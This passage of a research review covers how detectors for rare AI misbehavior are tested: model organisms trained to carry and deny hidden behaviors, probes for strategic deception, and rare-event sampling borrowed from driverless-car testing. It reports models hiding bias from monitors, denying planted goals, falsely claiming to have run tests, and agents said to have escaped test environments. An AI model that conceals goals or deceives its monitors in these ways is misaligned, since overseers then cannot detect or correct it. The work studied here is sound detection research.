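*SYNRARE* (Truong and Röttger, 2026) describes a tool built on Synthea, which simulates a patient's medical history from birth using rules written by medical experts. The user chooses a common disease, such as bronchitis, and shifts the distributions of its symptoms and test results to create an imaginary rare variant. Because the user controls how different the variant is, a developer can measure how small a difference an algorithm can detect. Truong and Röttger intend the records only for this kind of technical comparison, not for learning about a real disease,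 and acknowledge that the simulated histories are "idealized". Real records have gaps and misleading details. An algorithm that misses a large difference in clean records is unlikely to find a small one in messy records, but nobody knows how large the difference is for a disease that has hardly been observed.

### Planting a behavior in a language model

AI researchers make artificial cases in two main ways. They can write a prompted scenario, which gives an ordinary model an instruction or incentive to misbehave. Or they can create a model organism, which is a model they deliberately train to have a known bad behavior so that they can test methods on it.

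Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 model organisms in *AuditBench* from the open model Llama 3.3 70B to test ways of finding hidden behaviors. They used 14 behaviors, such as inventing citations, flattering users, and subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behavior in some models with example conversations that demonstrated it and in others with documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess. They had two methods for this, and one worked better than the other.

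An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the target model to continue.

Success depended on how the researchers planted and concealed the behavior. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models that learned the behavior from documents and had weaker training against confessing it, but 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and had stronger training. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 87% of runs on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful. A developer who tested only on the easier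 models would greatly overestimate the best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group better represents future models, and they recommend testing on many kinds.

All 56 models had a planted behavior, so these success rates are closer to sensitivity than to overall accuracy. An agent that always makes ten guesses would also flag a harmless model. The test may also be somewhat circular, as synthetic patients are, because one Claude model wrote the example conversations and another acted as the investigator.

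Training a behavior into a model can damage the model in ways that affect the test. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking whether the trained model shows the behavior when it should, whether it keeps its general abilities, and whether its reasoning and internal activations still look natural. They rechecked 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. Compared with the original model, these models scored 86% on a chat test and 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. At least one gave no explanation when asked for its reasons, because it had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no".

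Such damage can make a detection tool look worse than it would on a realistic model. In another set of 19 organisms, Wang and colleagues tested a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It revealed more about the planted behavior in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The bias can also go the other way, because narrow training can leave traces in the activations that reveal its subject. Wang and colleagues recommend mixing the trained model with the original:

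new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

Lowering *q* from 1 toward 0 restores the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behavior, so researchers have to find a compromise.

### How a deception label can be wrong

Researchers can easily confirm that a model invents citations, but strategic deception is harder to confirm because calling a reply strategic deception is a claim about what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues describe three ways this claim can be wrong.

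The reply may be a conditioned response. A stick insect misleads predators through its appearance alone. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. An experimenter can distinguish a habit from a strategy by varying what the other party believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly skeptical, it is probably acting from habit.

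Researchers have rarely run the equivalent experiment on language models. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarize loan applications. Its training rewarded bias toward certain nationalities but penalized any mention of nationality. The model began to describe disfavored applicants more critically, and its monitor did not catch this. The model may have planned to conceal its bias, or it may have acquired a habit of criticizing some nationalities, and the summaries would look the same either way.

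The model may also be playing a role. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility, and the President asks it about a possible breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. MASK would count this reply as dishonest, although a novelist who writes a lying character is not lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it very often named an AI researcher or engineer, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications. This suggests evaluation awareness, although Gemini may not have considered who wrote the prompts until it was asked.

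Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Its claims to be Qwen looked like lies, but the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop them. When they instead told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, or gave it a role from MASK, it usually stopped when told to stop role-playing. They concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed its belief about itself, so its false answers were honest mistakes.

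An "honest" label can be wrong too. In another MASK scenario, a model admitted that a church's staff knew about rodents in the building, but invented a pest control service and other reassuring details. MASK checked only whether the model had lied about the staff's knowledge, so it labeled the reply honest.

Smith and colleagues trace these difficulties to the connection between beliefs, desires and actions. An observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. Its only actions in a conversation are words, so an observer often has nothing else to compare its claims with.

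### Five ways around the labeling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around this problem and find each one useful but insufficient.

Researchers could look for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a falsehood detector might expose a deceptive model if someone questions it afterward. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes. A model that learns to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may know the answer is wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether false statements made in role-play count as known falsehoods. A falsehood detector would also miss deception that uses only true statements.

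Another source of labels is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues consider this approach sound for 2025 models. But it labels deceptive answers as honest when the model doesn't write down its intent. A detector that only recognizes written plans to deceive would get a perfect score even if it missed all the other deception. Future models may be able to reason more without writing anything down, or may write in a way that monitors cannot read.

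Training a model organism changes what the model does but may leave its beliefs unchanged. One technique is to train the model on documents that present a false claim as true. Researchers must then check whether the model believes the claim, using the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. If they also train it to hide the belief, they lose the most direct evidence that the belief exists. Smith and colleagues see some promise in using beliefs that affect other behavior, such as a belief about the user's gender that the model denies having but uses when it writes.

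Cases from real use may offer better evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. However, they often have more possible explanations than a designed test, and Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models at the time did not yet deceive strategically in such settings. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) has since described several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked organizations or tried to mislead people. These incidents may include strategic deception, but researchers would still have to rule out simpler explanations for each.

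The remaining option is to build detectors on simple cases and hope they generalize. Smith and colleagues accept that this may work, as it has in other areas of machine learning, but object that researchers cannot currently test whether it has worked for strategic deception. A developer would want evidence that it had before acting on an alarm, especially if that meant they had to stop using a model that otherwise seemed safe.

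### Evidence that simple cases generalize

Hollinsworth and colleagues have the best evidence so far for this hope. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a knowing falsehood, and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. Most of the falsehoods contradicted something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so a reader could label them without studying the model's beliefs. The researchers then tested the probes on very different material.

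The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When agents carried out hidden side tasks during computer work, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all the probes reached at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

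The third test used model organisms that denied having a hidden goal. An organism with the goal and one without it can give the same denial, so no reader could tell from the words alone which one was lying. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

These tests go well beyond the training examples, but only the political questions involved behavior that the models had acquired without the researchers' help. A language model judged whether those answers were true, and the researchers used only the clearest cases, which raises the same concern as leaving out poorly documented patients. The agents with side tasks had been instructed to do them. For the hidden goals, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the organism's reasoning and honest denials that the monitor did not flag. The organisms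 were also not very good at hiding. Comparing how likely an organism was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked if it had been truthful gave a median AUC of 0.913, slightly better than the probe's 0.908.

A probe that detects a model's false denials in one setting can fail on the same model in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. With users of the free service, for whom the model behaved normally, the probe caught only 2% of its denials of the same goal.

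The researchers suggest that the organism takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the denials were not lies and the probe was right. They explain the AUC of 0.63 similarly and support this with further experiments. The explanations are plausible, but rechecking mainly the cases where detector and label disagree tends to favor the detector, as it does in discrepancy analysis in medicine. A developer would also have reason to worry about a model whose harmful goal cannot be detected while a harmless persona is active.

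### Evidence that detectors learn the wrong signal

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had found that earlier detectors generalized much worse. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 of their own. One type believed that the user was a woman and denied it when asked, but used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. In the better of two versions, these organisms acted on that belief in 78% of new situations designed to reveal it.

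The researchers compared these model organisms with ordinary models told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Median on prompted lies | Median on model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

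A language model that read the organisms' chains of thought scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they had used the same chains of thought to select the organisms' lies. They describe the underlying problem as circular, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore use only lies that someone can already detect in some setting.

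Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven of their eight test organisms from this study, and their probes did much better on them. The newer probe had a median AUC of 0.908 on the organisms, compared with about 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' two probes. The comparison isn't exact because the two teams selected their cases differently, but more varied training data and probes that read several layers of the model may have partly overcome the earlier failure.

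Spontaneous lies may be harder to detect than instructed ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a detector on deceptive replies from two Llama models. The AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 when a prompt had told the model to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when it had not. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive replies were spontaneous, so a combined score could have hidden the detector's poor performance on them. A detector that caught 95% of the instructed replies and only 10% of the spontaneous ones would still catch 87% overall.

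A lie detector may learn to recognize the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting replies that stated nothing true or false about the question. Probes could still tell whether the prompt had told the model to be honest or deceptive. On the model's own replies in a game, such probes did not consistently score lies as more deceptive than honest statements.

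Instructed lies also differ from spontaneous ones in frequency and method. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9.38% of the time when lying was merely useful and 87.50% of the time when told to deceive. Spontaneous lies less often involved invented policies, omissions or coercion. The prompt that told models to deceive also included worked examples, which may explain some of the difference. A test set of instructed lies could have spectrum bias, like a medical study that recruits only patients with obvious symptoms.

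### What would test generalization

Researchers could test generalization more convincingly by fixing a detector and its alarm threshold in advance, then testing it on cases increasingly unlike its training examples. They might start with instructed lies, then use planted ones, then falsehoods that a model acquired in ordinary training. Reporting results for each group separately would show where performance starts to fall. Some spontaneous falsehoods are common enough to provide many real cases, as the political questions did, and these can serve the same purpose as lupus and scleroderma did for the symptom checker.

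Each group also needs controls for misleading clues. A detector should not flag a reply that contains no lie, even if the prompt tells the model to deceive, or a reply in which the model openly writes fiction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on role-played characters that state falsehoods. To find out whether a lie is strategic, researchers can vary what the listener knows, as with the skeptical dog owner. If an agent falsely claims that it ran a test, but stops making the claim once it learns that the user can see the log, it is probably responding to what the user will believe.

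Smith and colleagues propose testing lie detectors with adversarial games, which avoids having to label individual lies. Two copies of a model play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and only one copy can use the detector. Without the detector, each should win half the time. If the copy with the detector wins clearly more often, the detector provides useful information, even if nobody can say which statements were lies. About 400 games would be enough to estimate the win rate to within 5 percentage points. The games would have to vary, because in a game such as Werewolf a detector could succeed by identifying which player has the role that requires lying. The detector would also have to beat the simpler method of reading the other player's chain of thought.

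A harder test would be to train model organisms to evade the detector. Cooney and colleagues left this for future work but consider it an important next step. If a little training can defeat a detector, its good results on other organisms are weak evidence that it would catch a model with an incentive to evade detection.

### How much a good score is worth

A detector that fails on artificial cases is suspect, particularly if the cases are simple and their labels are sound, but the failure isn't conclusive. Smith and colleagues point out that a perfect detector of strategic deception might not flag conditioned responses, and a tool that would work on a normal model can fail on a damaged model organism. But a developer who still wants to rely on the detector should be able to explain why the failure doesn't matter, and test that explanation on new cases.

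A good score is harder to interpret. If a detector catches 300 out of 300 planted cases, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1% of cases like those. It gives no bound for cases that arise naturally. To get one, a developer would have to know what share *h* of natural cases the detector catches at least as often as the planted ones. If its sensitivity on the planted cases is *s*, then

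sensitivity to natural cases ≥ *h* × *s*

If *s* is 99% and *h* is 50%, the detector would catch at least 49.5% of natural cases. If *h* is unknown, the guaranteed minimum is zero, and making more planted cases does not raise it.

Artificial cases are more reliable for noticing when a detector gets worse. Ubie's developers wanted to know whether an update would harm the diagnosis of a particular disease, and the synthetic patients correctly predicted the three largest falls in sensitivity. An AI developer can likewise keep a fixed set of planted cases and run the detector on them after every update. A sudden drop in detections would justify an investigation even if nobody knew the detector's sensitivity to natural cases. The developer should keep some cases out of the training data, because otherwise the detector could keep scoring well on the planted cases while getting worse on everything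 else.

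## How importance sampling and splitting make rare failures frequent in simulation

Planted cases cannot show how often a behavior occurs in use, because the people who plant them decide how many there are. Engineers who can simulate a system can instead alter the simulation so that failures become common, record exactly how much they altered it, and use that record to calculate how rare the failures would have been in the unaltered simulation.

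### Drawing from an altered distribution

A fair die rolls a six one time in six. If a loaded die rolls a six half the time, counting each of its sixes as (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3 of a six gives the right rate for the fair die.

Importance sampling applies the same correction to a simulation. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an outcome *x* in real conditions, and *q*(*x*) its probability under the proposal, the altered distribution from which the tester samples. The true probability of failure is the sum of *p*(*x*) over all outcomes that are failures. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

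P(failure) = Σ *p*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

The last expression is an average over draws from the proposal, in which each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) and every other outcome counts as zero. The tester therefore draws *n* outcomes from *q*, adds up the weights of the failures, and divides by *n*. On average, the result equals the true probability of failure, as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero wherever a failure can occur.

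A standard normal variable, which follows the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exceeds 5 with a probability of 2.87 in 10 million. To estimate that probability with a relative error of 10%, naive sampling needs about 100 draws above 5, which requires about 350 million draws in total.

Now use a bell curve centered at 5 as the proposal. Half of the draws exceed 5, and each of these gets the weight

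*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = e^(12.5 − 5*x*)

A draw of exactly 5 counts as 3.7 millionths of a failure, and a draw of 6 as only 0.025 millionths. The more unevenly the weights are spread, the less precise the estimate:

relative error = √((*r* − 1)/*n*)

Here *r* is the average squared weight, counting non-failures as zero, divided by the square of the true probability. In this example *r* is about 6.7, so about 570 draws give an error of 10%. The tester does not have to center the curve perfectly. A curve centered at 3 needs about 6,000 draws for the same error, and one centered at 8 needs about 46,000, both far below 350 million.

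### A wrong answer with a small error bar

Suppose the system also fails when the variable falls below −5. The true probability of failure doubles to 5.73 in 10 million. If a tester knows only about the upper failure region and keeps the proposal centered at 5, the chance of drawing a value below −5 is about 8 in 10²⁴. The method is still correct on average, because such a draw would carry a weight of more than 10¹⁶, but in practice the draw will never occur.

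The 570 draws therefore give an estimate of about 2.87 in 10 million, half the true value, with a reported error of 10%. A million draws would reduce the reported error to 0.24%, but the estimate would still be about half the true value.

The missed side may also be the likelier one. If failures begin at −4 instead of −5, the true probability is about 320 in 10 million. Ten million naive draws would include about 320 failures and give an estimate with an error of about 6%. The same number of draws from the proposal would give an estimate 111 times too low, with a calculated error of less than 0.1%. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that it is not hard to find cases where importance sampling does much worse than naive sampling.

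*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version of this two-sided example. As the event becomes rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error the tester calculates from the samples will very probably grow much more slowly. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) found that when the proposal is poor and the sample is too small, the tester either finds no failures or estimates the probability of a smaller event contained in the real one, as happened here with values above 5.

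A test of driverless cars could go wrong in the same way. If engineers make other cars cut in more often, they will precisely measure how often cutting in causes crashes. But their estimate of all crashes will leave out those with pedestrians who step into the road, unless these are common enough to appear in the simulation without being made more frequent.

A tester who knows about both sides can fix this by taking half the draws from a curve centered at 5 and half from one centered at −5, which again gives a 10% error with about 570 draws. Arief and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a mixture like this is reliable if it has one component for every region of failure, centered on the most likely failure there. If the mixture leaves out a region, the estimate may be far too low.

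A tester can guard against missing failures in unknown regions by taking some draws from the unaltered distribution. If these make up a tenth of the sample, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the very large weights of the two-sided example. But the tester will discover an unknown kind of failure only about as fast as a naive test a tenth of the size would.

Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of estimating it exactly. They train a neural network on simulated successes and failures to draw a boundary that encloses every failure, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. A loose boundary makes the bound too high but still valid. The guarantee depends on the assumption, roughly, that making a failing situation more extreme never makes it safe. This is plausible for a car that follows too closely, since a shorter gap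 is no safer, but less plausible for a choice between swerving left and right.

### Effective sample size

Testers often judge a weighted sample by its effective sample size. With weights *w*, the usual formula is

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

*Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) explains the idea behind effective sample size as the number of independent draws from the target distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. In rare-event work, the target is the distribution of failures, so the tester applies the formula to the failures' weights. The result equals the number of failures if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest combined. If one of 1,000 failures weighs as much as the other 999 combined, the effective sample size falls to about 4.

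A low effective sample size is a useful warning that the estimate depends on a few draws. In the example with the proposal centered at 5, the 570 draws include about 285 failures, whose effective sample size is about 85. It stays the same if the system also fails below −5, because the formula uses only the weights of failures the tester has drawn. The repaired proposal, with a curve on each side, also gives about 85. The tester therefore cannot use the effective sample size to tell the correct estimate from the one that is half the true value.

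Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the formula's derivation relies on so many assumptions and approximations that the result can hardly be called a reasonable approximation of what it is supposed to measure. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) accepts the formula as a check on whether a proposal is suitable, but not as a measure of how well the tester has estimated a particular quantity.

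Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) provide a better measure of how many draws a proposal needs. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, they show that under fairly general conditions the number is roughly e^*D*, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of failures and the proposal, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. When failures are values above 5, e^*D* is about 3.5 million with naive sampling and about 5 with the proposal centered at 5. Estimates start to become useful at these sample sizes, and a 10% error takes roughly 100 times as many draws. To calculate *D*, however, a tester must already know where all the failures are.

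### Splitting one small probability into several larger ones

Splitting approaches a failure in stages. The tester defines a series of levels, each closer to failure than the last, which the system must pass through before it can fail. With five levels before failure,

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given level 5)

A probability of one in a million can then become six steps of one in ten, each easy to measure. If a step has probability *c* and the tester takes *N* independent samples, the square of the relative error is

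(1 − *c*)/(*Nc*)

With *c* = 0.1 and *N* = 1,000, each step's squared relative error is 0.009. The squared errors of the six steps add up to about 0.054, so the overall relative error is about 23%. The whole estimate uses 6,000 samples. The same number of naive draws would have a 99.4% chance of producing no failures, and a naive test would need about 18.5 million draws to reach the same 23% error.

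The levels have to be close together. Two steps of 1 in 1,000, with 3,000 samples each, also use 6,000 samples, but their combined error is about 82%.

To start simulations from a given level, the tester saves the state of a run that reaches it and continues from that state several times with fresh randomness. For a simulated car, the levels might be gaps of 20, 10 and 5 meters to the nearest vehicle. When a run reaches 10 meters, the tester might continue it as ten copies, each of which counts as a tenth of a run. Most of the copies will end safely, but a few may reach 5 meters, and the tester copies those again. Runs that stay far from danger take up no further computing time.

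Subset simulation adapts this to systems whose inputs are all drawn at the start, and chooses the levels automatically.

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the real distribution and score each by how close the system comes to failure.
2. Keep the 100 closest. The lowest score among them becomes the next level.
3. Make small random changes to these 100 until there are 1,000 inputs again. Reject any change that drops below the level, and accept the others by a rule that keeps inputs in their natural proportions.
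4. Repeat until at least 100 of the 1,000 inputs are failures. Each earlier round contributes a factor of one in ten, and the share of failures in the last round contributes the final factor.

Inputs that descend from the same ancestor resemble one another, so the samples are not independent and the error is usually larger than 23%. If all the survivors descend from a few inputs in one region, subset simulation can miss the other regions, as importance sampling can. Arief and colleagues warn that the resulting underestimate may go unnoticed.

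Splitting depends on a score that measures closeness to failure. If the score recorded only "crash" or "no crash", every safe run would get the same score and the tester would not know which ones to copy. A misleading score can be worse. If it measures only the gap to the car in front, the tester will copy runs heading for a rear-end collision and may discard one in which a truck is about to hit the car from the side. In the two-sided example, using *x* as the score would lead only to values above 5, while using its distance from zero would lead to both sides. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019), which applies splitting to models of how component faults combine into system failures, describes finding a good score as a well-known and highly non-trivial task.

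### Searching for a proposal with the cross-entropy method

Testers can also use a graded score to search for an importance sampling proposal. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal the true probability of failure, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But testers would already need to know that probability to construct this proposal.

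*Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) describes the cross-entropy method, in which the tester chooses the distribution closest to the ideal from a simpler family. The tester usually starts with a milder event, such as exceeding 2, and fits a proposal to the draws that reach it. The new proposal produces more extreme draws, which the tester uses to fit the next proposal, and this repeats until failures are common.

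If the family consists of bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the best one is centered on the average failing value. For values above 5, that average is 5.19. For the two-sided event, the average is zero, so the best curve is the original one and the search gains nothing. In practice, a search based on a few early draws may drift to one side and produce an estimate that is half the true probability. The family has to be flexible enough to cover both sides, and the early draws must include failures from each.

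### Training traffic to test a driverless car

A drive is much harder to reweight than a single number, because it contains thousands of decisions by other drivers. The weight of the whole drive is the product of the weights of all these decisions, and such products quickly come to vary widely from drive to drive. If altering one decision raises the average squared weight by 10%, altering 100 independent decisions raises it nearly 14,000-fold. Liu and Feng said this growth in variance was why most importance-sampling tests of driverless cars had covered only simple scenarios. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer likewise say in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) that existing methods do not scale to long sequences of decisions in complex environments.

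In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by altering very few decisions. They used records of real driving to build a simulation of ordinary traffic, in which each vehicle chooses one of 33 actions every tenth of a second (a lane change to either side or one of 31 rates of acceleration). In the accelerated test, the other vehicles still behave naturally nearly all the time, but when a crash becomes possible, the most threatening vehicle is more likely than usual to make a dangerous maneuver.

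The simulation records both the natural probability of an event and the probability used in the test. Suppose a driver would naturally cut in dangerously at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the test raises this to one in ten. If the driver cuts in, the simulation multiplies the drive's weight by 0.001. Otherwise, it multiplies the weight by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11.

The researchers trained a neural network to set the probability of a dangerous maneuver. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward penalized crashes that carried large weights, because large weights make the estimate imprecise. Most moments on the road involve no danger and would have obscured the useful information, so the researchers discarded them during training. In their basic experiment, a 400-meter drive on a two-lane highway, this removed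 99.78% of the time steps.

Naive testing needed about 190 million of these drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the accelerated test needed an average of 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. In six other highway experiments, with two or three lanes and drives of up to 25 kilometers, the accelerated test was about 940 to 2,300 times faster. Without retraining, the same traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model, about 1,000 times faster than naive testing.

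Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the accelerated test as in natural traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold because the weights were uneven. The 91,000 accelerated drives contained about 290 crashes, but these gave the same precision as about 30 crashes in natural traffic.

#### How the researchers checked the estimate

Feng and colleagues also ran about 234 million naive drives in the same simulation. The weighted results of 3.15 million accelerated drives agreed with the naive results on the overall crash rate, crash types, impact speeds and several measures of near misses. This is the right way to check for a hidden error, because the naive drives do not depend on a guess about where crashes happen.

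The check has limited precision. At a crash rate of 1.58 per 10 million drives, the naive test contained only about 37 crashes, so its relative error was about 16%. If the accelerated test had missed half of all crashes, the check would probably have revealed it. But it could not have revealed that the accelerated test missed a type of crash that made up 5% of the total, since only about two such crashes would be expected in the naive test.

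The researchers found an error of this kind in another version of their method, in which the background traffic generated its own training data as its behavior changed. The traffic became much better at causing crashes, but the test underestimated the crash rate. A tester without a naive result for comparison might have taken the many crashes as a sign of success.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks. The other vehicles were virtual, but the car's software received them as if they were on the track. The estimates reached the 30% precision target after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Naive testing would have needed about 25 million and 21 million. No one could run a real car through that many tests to check, so this speed-up of more than 100,000 times has much weaker support than the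 one in simulation. Tsinghua University's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles* adds that it remains to be seen how far national authorities will accept such tests in place of road testing.

### A closer look at the traffic model

Agreement between two tests in the same simulation shows that the reweighting works, but not that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, tried to make both the crashes and the ordinary driving in their simulation realistic. They gave each simulated driver a small probability of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They then repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of different human errors and reran the simulation until the mix of crash types was close to that in real crash records.

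The companion study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, reports 2.93 crashes per million miles among simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 in five years of records from Michigan. This agreement is limited evidence of the simulation's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned it to match real crashes. A stronger test would be to tune the simulation on one city and predict crashes in another.

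Liu and colleagues used this traffic to test Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. From about 3,500 accelerated laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed faults the researchers had not been looking for. In one small roundabout, the software sometimes replanned its route around an entering vehicle and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a test with a few fixed scenarios could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

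The study does not compare its estimate for Autoware with a naive one, although such a check would have been feasible. At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 33,000 simulated miles would contain 100 crashes, enough for a relative error of 10%. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million miles for the same precision, which makes the naive test impractical. An unsafe car is therefore a good opportunity to check the method before using it on a safe one.

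The researchers also gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects instead of making it find them with cameras and other sensors. The estimated crash rate therefore excludes any crash caused by the car failing to see something, no matter how many laps it runs. Liu and colleagues say their simulation differs from real driving mainly in its unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic human behavior.

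The way the test chooses dangerous maneuvers could also hide failures. Each maneuver's score is its natural probability multiplied by the estimated chance that it causes a crash, and the estimate assumes that the tested car responds like a human driver. A maneuver that a human would handle easily therefore gets a low score, even if the software handles it badly. The test makes such maneuvers little or no more frequent than they are in ordinary traffic, so failures peculiar to the software may remain rare.

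### What made acceleration possible

Four features of driving made these tests workable.

- The failure has a clear definition. A program can recognize a collision in a simulation almost without error, so the estimate does not depend on a grader's judgment.
- Engineers have a credible model of traffic. They can build it from recorded driving and compare its crash rate with public records. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator used in the 2026 study, points out that tests made of predefined scenarios cannot give a reliable crash rate, because the scenarios do not occur in the proportions found on real roads.
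- The simulation supplies the probability of every action under both natural and altered traffic, so the weights are exact. Language models also calculate a probability for each word they generate, which makes reweighting their outputs possible.
- Danger comes in degrees. Distance, speed and time to collision show that one safe drive came closer to a crash than another, which tells the tester which vehicle to alter and when. These measures work because a collision follows from the physical movements that lead up to it, and a tester can see those movements even when the crash never happens.

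## Estimating rare outputs of language models by sampling

Testers can calculate exact weights for a language model's outputs, as engineers do for simulated traffic, but they lack most of the other conditions that made the driving tests work. A grader usually has to decide what counts as a failure, nobody has a trusted model of the prompts users will send, and testers can rarely tell from a harmless answer how close it came to being harmful. Researchers have still adapted importance sampling and splitting to language models, mostly in 2026.

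### Chance in the inputs and chance in the outputs

These researchers estimate two different probabilities. The first is the chance that a randomly drawn input triggers the behavior. Wu and Hilton introduced this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a small model's top prediction would be a chosen token when the input was random. The model always output its top prediction, so only the input was random.

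The second is the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed input triggers the behavior when the model samples its answer. Angell and colleagues found far more failures in Llama-3.1-8B when they sampled 10,000 random answers per request than when they took only the single most likely answer. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. A method that varies the input but always takes the most likely answer would measure only the lower figures.

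### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability by importance sampling. Their proposal is a version of the same model that refuses less often. They make it by shifting the model's internal activations as it writes, without retraining it. A grader then labels each answer, and only the harmful ones count:

estimated probability = (1/*n*) × sum over harmful answers of *p*(answer)/*q*(answer)

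Here *p*(answer) is the probability that the original model would write exactly that answer, and *q*(answer) is the probability that the altered model would. Each is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. Suppose the original model gives the first three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9, and the altered model gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The weight so far is (0.02/0.6) × (0.5/0.6) × (0.9/0.9), or about 0.028. If 300 of 1,000 answers are harmful and their final weights average 1/3,000, the estimate is 1 in 10,000.

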